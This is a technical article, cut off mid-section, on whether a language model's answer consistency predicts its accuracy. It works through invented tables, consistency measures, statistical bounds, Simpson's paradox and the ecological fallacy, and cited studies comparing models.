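# Consistency and accuracy in language models: comparing models versus judging single answers

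## The two claims and how consistency is measured

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually picking each token partly at random from the more likely candidates. A model asked the same question five times may therefore give several different answers. Rewording the question without changing its meaning may also change the answer. Consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Much of the interest in consistency comes from being able to measure it without knowing the correct answers, because these are expensive to collect and may not exist yet for new questions.

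The hope is that consistency reveals something about accuracy. It comes in two versions, which people often run together. The model-level claim is that language models which answer more consistently are more accurate overall. The item-level claim is that when a given model answers a question consistently, that answer is more likely to be correct. ("Item" is the testing profession's word for a single question.)

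Which claim matters depends on the decision. Suppose a bank has to choose among three models and has no labelled questions, meaning questions whose correct answers are already known. If the model-level claim holds, the bank can ask all three models its own questions several times and choose the most consistent model. This situation is realistic in finance. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, note that proprietary data and compliance rules often stop firms from sharing labels.

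Someone who already has a model and wants to know whether to trust a particular answer needs the item-level claim, as do many automated systems. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists some that use agreement among a model's samples as a confidence score to route questions between models, to decline to answer, or to decide how many more samples to draw. Neither claim can replace the other. The bank could have a ranking of models and still not know which of the top model's answers are wrong, or know that every model's more consistent answers are its better ones and still not know which model to buy.

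### One table, two comparisons

The answers can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Each cell holds several answers because the experimenter asked that model that question several times. The small invented example below has three models, four multiple-choice questions (options A to D) and five samples per cell.

| Model | Question 1 (correct: A) | Question 2 (correct: B) | Question 3 (correct: C) | Question 4 (correct: D) | Average majority share | Average accuracy |
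|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | A A A A A | B B B B C | C C A B D | A A A D D | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Birch | A A A A A | B B B B B | A A A A A | D D D D B | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cedar | A A A B C | B B C C C | B B A C D | D D D A A | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Majority share is the fraction of a model's sampled answers to a question that match its most common answer. Accuracy is the fraction of answers that are correct. The last two columns show the average of each measure over the row.

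The model-level claim compares the rows of the table, one for each model. Each model has an average consistency and an average accuracy, so the table gives three points. The model-level correlation is the correlation across those points, here 0.89. Three points are too few to count as evidence, and they only illustrate the calculation. Because the correlation uses only the averages, it doesn't depend on which questions a model answered inconsistently.

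The item-level claim stays inside one row and compares its cells. Alder's row supplies four points, one for each question:

| Alder | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Majority correctness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Majority correctness is 1 if the most common answer to a question is right and 0 otherwise. The item-level correlation between consistency and majority correctness is 0.26 for Alder and −0.33 for Birch. Birch's answers varied only on question 4, which it got right, and it gave the same wrong answer to question 3 in all five samples. A wrong answer repeated in every sample is called a self-consistent error. Agreement between samples doesn't distinguish this error from Birch's correct answer to question 1, which was also the same every time.

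Zhang and colleagues sort cells like these into four groups, by whether the answers are consistent and whether they are right. With a cutoff of 0.8 for the majority share, Alder's first cell is consistent and right, Birch's third is consistent and wrong, Alder's third is inconsistent but right, and Cedar's third is inconsistent and wrong. Under the item-level claim, consistent cells should have a lower error rate than inconsistent ones, though many consistent cells could still be wrong.

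### Measures of consistency

"Consistency" has several meanings in the field. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, mention factual alignment and logical soundness among its other meanings. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend "self-consistency" to relations between answers to different inputs, so that a model is inconsistent if it shifts its answer towards an opinion the user has stated, or accepts both a fact and a statement that contradicts it. Both claims about accuracy concern only whether the answer to a single question stays the same. There are several ways to measure this, and they can rank the same two cells differently.

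Majority share is the simplest. With $n$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and most common answer $\bar a$,

$$\text{majority share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\bar a],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For Alder on question 4 (A A A D D) the result is 3/5, or 0.6.

Majority share has to be compared with the lowest value it can take. Ding, who drew 50 samples per question, puts this minimum near 1/4 for questions with four options. It is far lower for competition problems whose answer can be any integer from 0 to 999. With only five samples and four options, majority share can't fall below 0.4, because at least one option must come up twice. A model guessing at random would average about 0.50, so Cedar's 0.55 is only slightly better than chance, even though it looks like moderate consistency.

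Pairwise agreement asks how often two samples match each other:

$$\text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{\text{number of matching pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Five answers make ten pairs. In A A A D D, the three As give three matching pairs and the two Ds give one, so pairwise agreement is 4/10, or 0.4. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) gives one minus pairwise agreement as an uncertainty score called the variation ratio. Unlike majority share, pairwise agreement depends on whether the minority answers match each other. Cedar's answers to question 1 (A A A B C) also have a majority share of 0.6, but only three of their ten pairs match.

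The same formula works over rewordings instead of repeated samples. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, rewrite each problem in seven ways that preserve its meaning and count the matches among the 21 resulting pairs. In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered a competition problem about a complex number with five options. The rewordings included reordering the premises, recasting the problem as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, laying the options out as a table, and translating it into Chinese. Two versions produced the correct answer, E, three produced A, and two produced no answer that the software could extract. Bao and colleagues count a missing answer as matching nothing, so there are 1 + 3 = 4 matching pairs and the agreement is 4/21, about 0.19. Without the two missing answers it would be 4/10, so much of the low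 score comes from failed extraction rather than changed answers.

Repeated sampling and rewording test different things, and their results differ most at low temperature. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated samples agree almost perfectly. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) rightly calls this consistency trivial. Rewording can still change the answer. A majority share therefore means little unless the temperature is known, and studies use different temperatures. Lyu and colleagues sampled mainly at 0.4, and Ding sampled at 1.0. This is a problem for the model-level claim, because comparing models sampled at different temperatures partly compares the settings.

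All of these measures assume that someone can tell when two answers are the same. With options A to D that is easy. With free text it isn't: "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings and the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and put two of them in one group if each entails the other, a judgement they leave to a language model or a dedicated entailment tool. Then they compute the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups. In the version that needs only the answers and not the model's internal probabilities, with $k$ groups and a fraction $p_j$ of the samples in group $j$,

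$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \ln p_j .$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France five times and answers "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital is Paris", "Lyon" and "The capital is Lyon". Grouped by meaning, the answers form one group of three and one of two, and the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), about 0.67. If each string counted as its own answer, the entropy would be ln 5, about 1.61, which is the maximum for five samples under the formula in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026). The entropy is zero when every answer falls into one group, so lower values mean higher consistency, the reverse of the other scales.

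The grouping step can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the software separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, which made the model look uncertain when it wasn't. Small samples cause a different error, because they may miss answers the model gives rarely. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that this version of semantic entropy is too low on average at the usual sample sizes, typically ten. Five samples are enough for a worked example but too few for a reliable measurement.

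The two cells with a majority share of 0.6 show how much the choice of measure matters. The third row of the table below gives a measure Lyu and colleagues proposed, the top answer's share minus the runner-up's.

| Measure | Alder, question 4 (A A A D D) | Cedar, question 1 (A A A B C) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Top share minus second share | 0.20 | 0.40 |
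| Entropy (lower is more consistent) | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Alder's cell is more consistent than Cedar's by pairwise agreement and entropy, since its answers take only two values. Cedar's cell is more consistent by the gap between first and second place, because no other single answer is nearly as common as A. Entropy can also give either ranking, depending on whether it is normalized. Lyu and colleagues divide it by the maximum possible for the number of distinct answers and subtract the result from one. On that scale Cedar's cell scores 0.14 and Alder's 0.03, so Cedar's is the more consistent. Two studies that both report on "consistency" may therefore have ranked the same cells differently.

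### Accuracy and majority correctness

Accuracy can also be measured in more than one way. Alder's answers to questions 3 and 4 have the same accuracy, 0.4, but the majority vote is correct only on question 3. There (C C A B D), the wrong answers are all different, so two correct samples are enough to win the vote. On question 4 (A A A D D), all three wrong answers are A, and they outvote the two correct ones. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, start from the problem that majority voting often misses a correct answer that is among the samples, as it does on question 4. They train a small ranking model to choose the answer instead.

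The right measure of correctness depends on which answer the user receives. A chatbot that answers once gives the user a single sample, and accuracy is the chance that this sample is correct. A system that votes among several samples returns the most common answer, which is why Ding makes majority correctness the primary outcome. Separating accuracy from majority correctness also matters statistically, because when the majority answer is right, accuracy on that question equals majority share by definition. A correlation between accuracy and majority share therefore partly compares a quantity with itself.

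### How the item-level claim entered the field

Voting is where the item-level claim came in. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, were working with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The usual practice was to take one greedy output. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 40 lines of reasoning, ignored everything but the final answers, and returned the answer with the most votes:

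$$a_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" named the method self-consistency, so in much of the literature that word means a way of choosing an answer, not a measurement. The paper's hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. In one example, the question is how much Janet earns from her ducks' eggs. The greedy output was $14, which is wrong. The five sampled outputs were $26, $18, $14, $18 and $18, and the most common answer, $18, is correct.

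On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the score of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, from 17.1% to 27.7%. Voting helps if the most common answer is right more often than the greedy one. The gain therefore doesn't establish the item-level claim, which also requires that a large majority be right more often than a narrow one.

Wang and colleagues supported the claim about single answers with one plot. It set consistency, the percentage of sampled outputs that agreed with the winning answer, against accuracy for LaMDA-137B on GSM8K. Because the plot covers only one model, the caption's statement that consistency "is correlated with model's accuracy" refers to how far that model's samples agreed, not to differences between models. Wang and colleagues concluded that low consistency on an item can serve as a sign of low confidence, and gives a model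 some ability to "know when it doesn't know". Their text reports no correlation coefficient. The plot is also dated, since the model failed more than seven in ten of these school problems even with voting. Later audits on harder questions, including Ding's, have quantified the link.

Evidence from the same year was less favorable to the model-level claim. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) examined OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The larger models tended to be more consistent but less truthful, and the accuracy measures did not correlate with the consistency measures. Greedy decoding gave much more consistent but less accurate answers than nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens.

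## What the arithmetic allows: why one claim can hold without the other

LaMDA was right more often on maths problems where its samples agreed, but the more consistent OPT models were not more truthful. Both findings can hold because accuracy and consistency limit each other only loosely. Consistency can indicate which of a model's answers are likely to be right without indicating which models are more accurate, and the reverse is also possible.

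### How much consistency a given accuracy forces

Suppose a model answers a question with $K$ options and picks the right one with probability $a$. Two samples match if both are right, which has probability $a^2$, or if both contain the same wrong answer. The chance of a shared wrong answer depends on how the model divides its remaining probability, $1-a$, among the $K-1$ wrong options. It is lowest if the model picks every wrong option equally often and highest if the model always makes the same mistake. So

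$$a^2+\frac{(1-a)^2}{K-1}\;\le\;\text{expected pairwise agreement}\;\le\;a^2+(1-a)^2 .$$

With four options and $a = 0.6$, for example, agreement must lie between 0.41 and 0.52.

Over a whole test, average agreement is at least the value of the lower expression at the average accuracy. This is because the expression is a convex function of $a$ (its graph curves upward), and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. A model with an average accuracy of 0.9 must therefore have an average agreement of at least 0.81, which is 0.9², however many options there are. The upper limit no longer applies, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same question has an agreement of 1, whether it is right on all the questions or on none.

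| Average accuracy | Lowest possible average agreement (four options) | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |

A model's most common answer to a question appears at least as often as the right answer, so its average majority share can never be lower than its average accuracy.

Low consistency also limits accuracy. On four-option questions, a model with an average agreement of 0.5 can't be more than 68% accurate. High consistency, however, is compatible with any accuracy. A model that always picks option A is perfectly consistent, and it scores 25% if each of the four positions holds the right answer equally often. In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) found that Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, came close to this. It chose option D in 89.6% of cases and scored 24.5% on their four-option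 questions about Arabic proverbs. If each answer were an independent draw with that preference, two answers to the same question would match at least 80% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare different models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. For two models with 50% accuracy, the figure is 25%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, counts a match whenever two observers are both right or both wrong. By that measure, independent observers with 95% accuracy match 90.5% of the time, so raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

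This weakens some of the evidence for the model-level claim. Even if each model's average agreement fell at random between its floor and 1, the more accurate models would still tend to be more consistent, because their floors are higher. A positive model-level correlation is therefore unsurprising when some of the models have near-perfect accuracy. Among models with accuracies between 0.4 and 0.6, the floor for four options only rises from 0.28 to 0.41, and the correlation could easily have either sign.

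Goel and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the most that could remain:

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}} .$$

They apply the correction to pairs of models, but it also works for two samples from one model, with the lower bound above as the expected agreement. If one model has accuracy 0.9 and agreement 0.95, and another has accuracy 0.5 and agreement 0.80, their corrected agreements are 0.73 and 0.70, much closer than the raw figures. Because the correction uses accuracy, it can help a researcher test the model-level claim but can't help a bank that has no labels.

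Some definitions of consistency tie it much more closely to accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, study bundles of slightly altered questions whose right answers may differ, and count a model as consistent on a bundle only if it gets every question in it right. With 100 bundles of two questions, a model with 90% accuracy must be consistent on between 80 and 90 bundles, and one with 40% accuracy on between 0 and 40. A model that is always wrong scores zero, however stable its answers. Because accuracy sets both an upper and a lower limit on this measure, a correlation between the two across models is to be expected.

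Johnson and Marasović propose "relative consistency", which adjusts consistency for accuracy. It is the probability that an equally accurate model, with its correct answers distributed at random, would be no more consistent than the model being evaluated. In their example, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while one with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of only 37.1%. The second model is more consistent than the first, but less consistent than one would expect from its accuracy.

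### When agreement equals accuracy

Agreement between models would reveal their accuracy without labels under one condition. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) studied neural networks that share a training procedure but differ in its random elements, and proved that two such networks disagree, on average, exactly as often as they err if the collection of networks is calibrated. Calibration means that of all the answers that get 70% of the networks' votes, 70% are right, and likewise for every other percentage.

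*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives a short version of the proof. If a model gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$, its expected agreement is $\sum_k p_k^2$. Its expected accuracy is $\sum_k p_k t_k$, where $t_k$ is the probability that $k$ is the right answer. If the model is calibrated, $t_k$ equals $p_k$ on average, so the two sums are the same.

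Without calibration, accuracy and agreement can differ widely. In Kirsch and Gal's example, A is the right answer 70% of the time and B 30%, but the model outputs A only 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, while its agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Kirsch and Gal call the method circular because checking calibration on new data requires labels for that data. They also found that calibration got worse where the networks disagreed more, which is where an error estimate would be most useful.

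Even an exact match between average agreement and average accuracy would not show that agreement tracks accuracy on individual items. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* cites an earlier finding by Nakkiran and Bansal that disagreement was larger than error on a significant fraction of individual inputs and smaller on another fraction. Those differences can cancel out in the average.

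### Agreement on a single question

With two options there is only one possible wrong answer, so the floor and the ceiling coincide:

$$\text{expected pairwise agreement}=a^2+(1-a)^2=\tfrac12+2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 .$$

Agreement now depends only on how far $a$ is from one half. A question the model gets right 90% of the time has an agreement of 0.82, and so does one it gets wrong 90% of the time. The plot of agreement against $a$ is U-shaped, and the same pattern appears in data from real models.

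Consider a model facing five two-option questions:

| Probability of the right answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The item-level correlation between the two rows is zero because every question with $a$ above one half has a partner equally far below it with the same agreement, and their contributions cancel. More generally, let $d = a - \tfrac12$. The covariance of $a$ with agreement is $2\left(E[d^3]-E[d]\,E[d^2]\right)$, where $E$ is the average over questions. If the values of $a$ are symmetric around one half, $E[d]$ and $E[d^3]$ are both zero, so the covariance is zero. The same pairing shows that majority correctness is also uncorrelated with agreement.

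Removing the 0.1 question gives a correlation of 0.75 over the remaining four, while removing the 0.9 question instead gives −0.75. The model's behavior on each question is the same in every case, so the item-level correlation depends partly on the test. In the symmetric case, with all five questions, the model is right only half the time overall. Models score higher than that on most published tests, which favors a positive correlation.

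Having more than two answer options makes agreement a better guide to accuracy only if the model's errors are spread across the wrong options. If they are spread evenly, agreement is lowest at $a = 1/K$, the level of random guessing, and above that level more agreement means a better chance of being right. But if the model always chooses the same wrong option when it errs, agreement again follows the two-option formula. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that wrong lines of reasoning agree with each other less often than right ones in effect assumes that errors are spread out.

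Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on that assumption. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. Tieman and Markou therefore estimate chance agreement for each question from the mistakes of other models, rather than assuming that wrong answers are evenly spread. Haj Ahmed and Grissom also report that models converge on the same wrong answers. Among the models that got an item wrong, the most popular wrong option drew 65% of the wrong answers in Arabic and 53% in Amharic, compared with 33% for an even spread.

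The 33% baseline is too low because the most popular option in a small group usually gets more than an equal share by luck. About ten of the 14 models were wrong on a typical Amharic question. If ten models picked at random from three wrong options, the most popular one would get 49% of the picks on average, so the Amharic figure is barely above chance. None of this directly measures whether one model's repeated samples make the same mistake.

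Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, because it only shows more precisely which answer the model favors, not whether that answer is correct. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, show that as votes accumulate, the winner converges exponentially fast on the model's favored answer, so accuracy on that question approaches one if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, wrong answers outvoted right ones more than a quarter of the time for both models they tested, gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

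### Splitting the pooled covariance

Many studies have a full table of models and questions and compute one correlation over all its cells. This pooled correlation mixes the model-level and item-level relations. The mixture is easiest to take apart using covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. (Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations.)

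Let $c_{mq}$ be the consistency of model $m$ on question $q$ and $y_{mq}$ its correctness, in a table of $M$ models and $Q$ questions with no missing cells. Each cell's consistency is the sum of four terms: the overall average, the amount by which the model's average differs from it, the amount by which the question's average differs from it, and whatever remains,

$$r^{c}_{mq}=c_{mq}-\bar c_{m}-\bar c_{q}+\bar c .$$

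Correctness splits in the same way. When the two sets of terms are multiplied and averaged over a complete table, all the cross-products vanish, leaving

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(c,y)}_{\text{pooled}}=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar c_m,\bar y_m)}_{\text{between models}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar c_q,\bar y_q)}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{MQ}\sum_{m,q} r^{c}_{mq}\,r^{y}_{mq}}_{\text{specific to a model and question}} .$$

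The model-level claim is about the part between models. The part between questions is shared difficulty. It is positive if the questions that models in general answer consistently are also the ones they generally get right. The last part is positive if a model tends to be right where it is more consistent than its own average and the question's average would predict.

The item-level covariance is computed from deviations from each model's own average. Each deviation, $c_{mq}-\bar c_m$, equals the question's deviation plus the remainder. The item-level covariance, averaged over models, is therefore the sum of the question and remainder parts. It doesn't include the part between models, so the two claims are independent. Raising or lowering a model's consistency by the same amount on every question changes the model-level covariance but not the item-level one.

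For Alder, Birch and Cedar, with majority share as consistency and majority correctness as correctness, the numbers are:

| Part | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Between models | 0.0153 |
| Between questions (shared difficulty) | 0.0222 |
| Specific to a model and question | −0.0097 |
| Item-level (sum of the two rows above) | 0.0125 |
| Pooled (item-level plus between models) | 0.0278 |

More than half of the pooled covariance comes from differences between the three models. The item-level covariance is positive only because of shared difficulty. All three models got question 1 right with fairly stable answers, and two of them got question 3 wrong. The specific part is negative mainly because of question 3, where Alder's answers were scattered but the winning one was right, while Birch repeated the same mistake five times. A user deciding whether to trust an answer may not care which part the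 item-level link comes from, but the distinction matters a great deal for whether consistency adds any information beyond knowing that a question is easy.

### Two worked examples

In the next two examples, each model answers 100 questions. An answer counts as consistent if the majority share reaches a chosen cutoff, and as right if the majority answer is correct.

Model P is consistent on 50 questions and model Q on 80.

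| | Consistent | Right among these | Inconsistent | Right among these | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50% |
| Q | 80 | 36 (45%) | 20 | 5 (25%) | 41% |
| Pooled | 130 | 66 (51%) | 70 | 25 (36%) | 45.5% |

The item-level claim holds for both models, since each is right 20 percentage points more often when it is consistent. The model-level claim fails, because Q is much more consistent than P but less accurate. This could easily happen if Q were a weaker model sampled at a lower temperature.

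The example also shows that using one consistency cutoff for several models is risky. Q's consistent answers are right 45% of the time, hardly more than P's inconsistent ones at 40%. A system that sent each question to whichever model answered more consistently would often pick Q when P was the better choice.

With models R and S it is the item-level claim that fails:

| | Consistent | Right among these | Inconsistent | Right among these | Right overall |
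|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 30 (50%) | 50% |
| S | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80% |
| Pooled | 120 | 84 (70%) | 80 | 46 (57.5%) | 65% |

S is both more consistent and more accurate than R, so the bank would choose well by picking the more consistent model. But within each model, consistent answers are no more likely to be right than inconsistent ones. If R declined to answer whenever it was inconsistent, it would skip 60 questions and still get half of the rest wrong. In the pooled row, consistent answers are right 70% of the time and inconsistent ones 57.5%. The gap arises only because two thirds of the consistent answers come from S, the better model, and three quarters of the inconsistent ones come from R.

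The correlations for the two examples are as follows.

| | Model-level | Item-level | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | −1 | 0.20 and 0.16 | 0.14 |
| R and S | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.13 |

With only two models that differ on both measures, the model-level correlation is always 1 or −1, so only its sign is informative. The pooled correlations are almost the same in the two examples, even though the claim that holds in one fails in the other. Someone given only the pooled figure couldn't tell which example it came from.

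### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Two statistical problems lie behind these examples and are easily confused. One is Simpson's paradox, in which an association appears, disappears or reverses when groups are pooled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces it to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, though the name comes from a 1951 paper by Simpson. In Simpson's example, 50% of patients recovered whether or not they got a treatment. Yet treated patients did better among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because women, who recovered less often with or without the treatment, made up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group.

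R and S are an example of what the encyclopedia calls Yule's association paradox, in which groups with no association show one when pooled. P and Q show a milder form, the amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled gap falls outside the range of the groups' gaps. The gap is 20 points in each model and 15 in the pooled data, but it doesn't change sign.

Full reversals occur in research on language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of how similarly a model represents two languages predicts how well skills learned in one carry over to the other. For recognizing names in text, the correlation over all 396 combinations of model and language pair was −0.18. Within each of the three models, it was positive, at 0.60, 0.37 and 0.51. The sign reversed because one model, AfriBERTa, had by far the highest average similarity and by far the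 worst average performance.

Such a reversal can happen only if the models differ in both average consistency and average accuracy. If either average were the same for all models, the between-model covariance would be zero, and the pooled covariance would have the same sign as the average item-level covariance. Simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that reversals happen in at most 3% of randomly generated tables. That low rate is only weak evidence against a reversal here, because language models differ widely in both accuracy and consistency.

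The ecological fallacy is the mistake of having only group averages and treating the correlation between them as if it described individuals. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) demonstrates it with the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born, and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118. But the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.619 across the nine census divisions and −0.526 across the 48 states. Places with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants were more likely to be illiterate.

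P and Q show the same pattern, with models in place of the divisions and questions in place of the people. The more consistent model is less accurate on average, but within each model, the more consistent answers are more likely to be right. Using the model averages to judge single answers is an ecological fallacy, and here it gives the wrong sign, although pooling the answers from both models does not.

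Robinson explained that averages fix only the totals. P was consistent on 50 of the 100 questions and right on 50, and those totals would be the same whether its consistent answers were all right or all wrong. Higher totals narrow the range of possible overlap. S was consistent on 80 questions and right on 80, so it must have been both on at least 60, which means at least 75% of its consistent answers were right. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) derives the same kind of limit for two observers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$. The share of items on which both are right or both are wrong must lie between $|p_i+p_j-1|$ and $1-|p_i-p_j|$.

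A group-level correlation can also mislead about the strength of a relation among individuals, even when its sign is right. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the larger census divisions. Similarly, a model-level correlation of 0.9, calculated from averages over thousands of questions, does not show how strong the relation is within any of the models.

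An equation in Robinson's paper connects the three correlations. Rearranged and applied to models, it reads

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\eta_c\,\eta_y\,r_{\text{model}}+\sqrt{1-\eta_c^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\;r_{\text{item}},$$

where $\eta_c^2$ is the fraction of the variance in consistency that lies between models, $\eta_y^2$ is the same fraction for correctness, and $r_{\text{item}}$ is an average of the item-level correlations. The more the models differ from each other, the more the pooled correlation reflects the model-level relation. For R and S, 17% of the variance in consistency and 10% of the variance in correctness lies between the models. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.13, even though the model-level correlation is 1.

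*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) shows how much this fraction can matter. It tested whether statistics computed from a model's internal representations predict an outcome on questions in several African languages, so the groups were languages, not models. One statistic had 76% of its variance between languages, and its correlation with the outcome fell from 0.296 when pooled to 0.061 within languages. Another had only 4% of its variance between languages, and its correlation was −0.009 when pooled and −0.127 within languages. Choosing between them by pooled correlation would have favored the first, although the second was more strongly correlated with the outcome within languages.

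## Across models: are the more consistent ones more accurate?

Studies that compare models' average consistency with their average accuracy disagree even on whether the correlation is positive or negative, partly because they measure different kinds of consistency. They also compare few models, so a handful of outliers can determine the result.

### Early results with opposite signs

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, followed up the 2022 study of OPT models by testing eight models, including Llama 2 13B and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They reworded each TruthfulQA question in four ways and used a classifier to judge whether a model's answers were paraphrases of each other. They concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent. However, the correlations they report all come from text-davinci-003's outputs, so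 they don't measure differences between models. Across the eight models, the averages they list for consistency and accuracy have a correlation of −0.47 or −0.77, depending on which of two automatic accuracy scores one uses.

That negative sign is probably due largely to the test, because a model too weak to have learned a common misconception can't repeat it. OPT-350M, a tiny model, had the lowest consistency of the eight (2.1%) and the highest score on both accuracy measures.

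In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) measured a different kind of consistency and found the opposite pattern, with the more consistent models being more accurate. They gave models number sequences that more than one rule could continue. One prompt asked for the next number and a separate prompt asked for the rule. The two answers counted as consistent if the rule produced the number. Consistency rose from 67% for text-davinci-003 to 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. Accuracy in naming the rule, on sequences with only one valid continuation, rose in the same order, from 31% to 50% to 59%. But these are only three models, all from one company. Stating a rule that fits one's own answer also takes mathematical skill, so this test of consistency partly measures ability.

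### Opposite trends for small and large models

In a larger study, model size seemed to explain the conflict. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five rewordings of every question. The options stayed in their original order, and each model's answer was its most likely token, so only the wording of the question varied. A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same option for the original and all five rewordings. On average, models did so for roughly 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

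Lunardi and colleagues then plotted consistency against accuracy. The correlation was −0.51 for models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 for larger ones. They described the whole plot as U-shaped, with high consistency at both ends of the accuracy scale. Taken at face value, this means the bank from the first section could use consistency to choose among large models but should avoid the most consistent small ones.

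Both figures are less certain than they look, because the plot's 204 points come from only 34 models, each tested on six benchmarks, and the six points from one model aren't independent. About 25 of the models are small and eight or nine are large (OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT-4o mini). If each model counted only once, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.75 to −0.14 for the small models and from about 0.26 to 0.95 for nine large ones. Even these intervals are too narrow, because some of the models are closely related. For example, the sample includes both Llama 3.1 70B and Nvidia's retrained version of it.

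A more specific problem with the negative correlation is that six of the small models have almost exactly the same scores: 0.22 on ARC-C, 0.25 on HellaSwag, 0.23 on MMLU and 0.27 on OpenBookQA, with differences of at most 0.01 on the other two benchmarks. The six come from five developers and include both BLOOM-560m and BLOOM-7b1, which is about 13 times the size. Random guessing can't explain the match, because a model that guessed on MMLU's 18,957 questions would score between 0.244 and 0.256 95% of the time, and all six scored 0.23.

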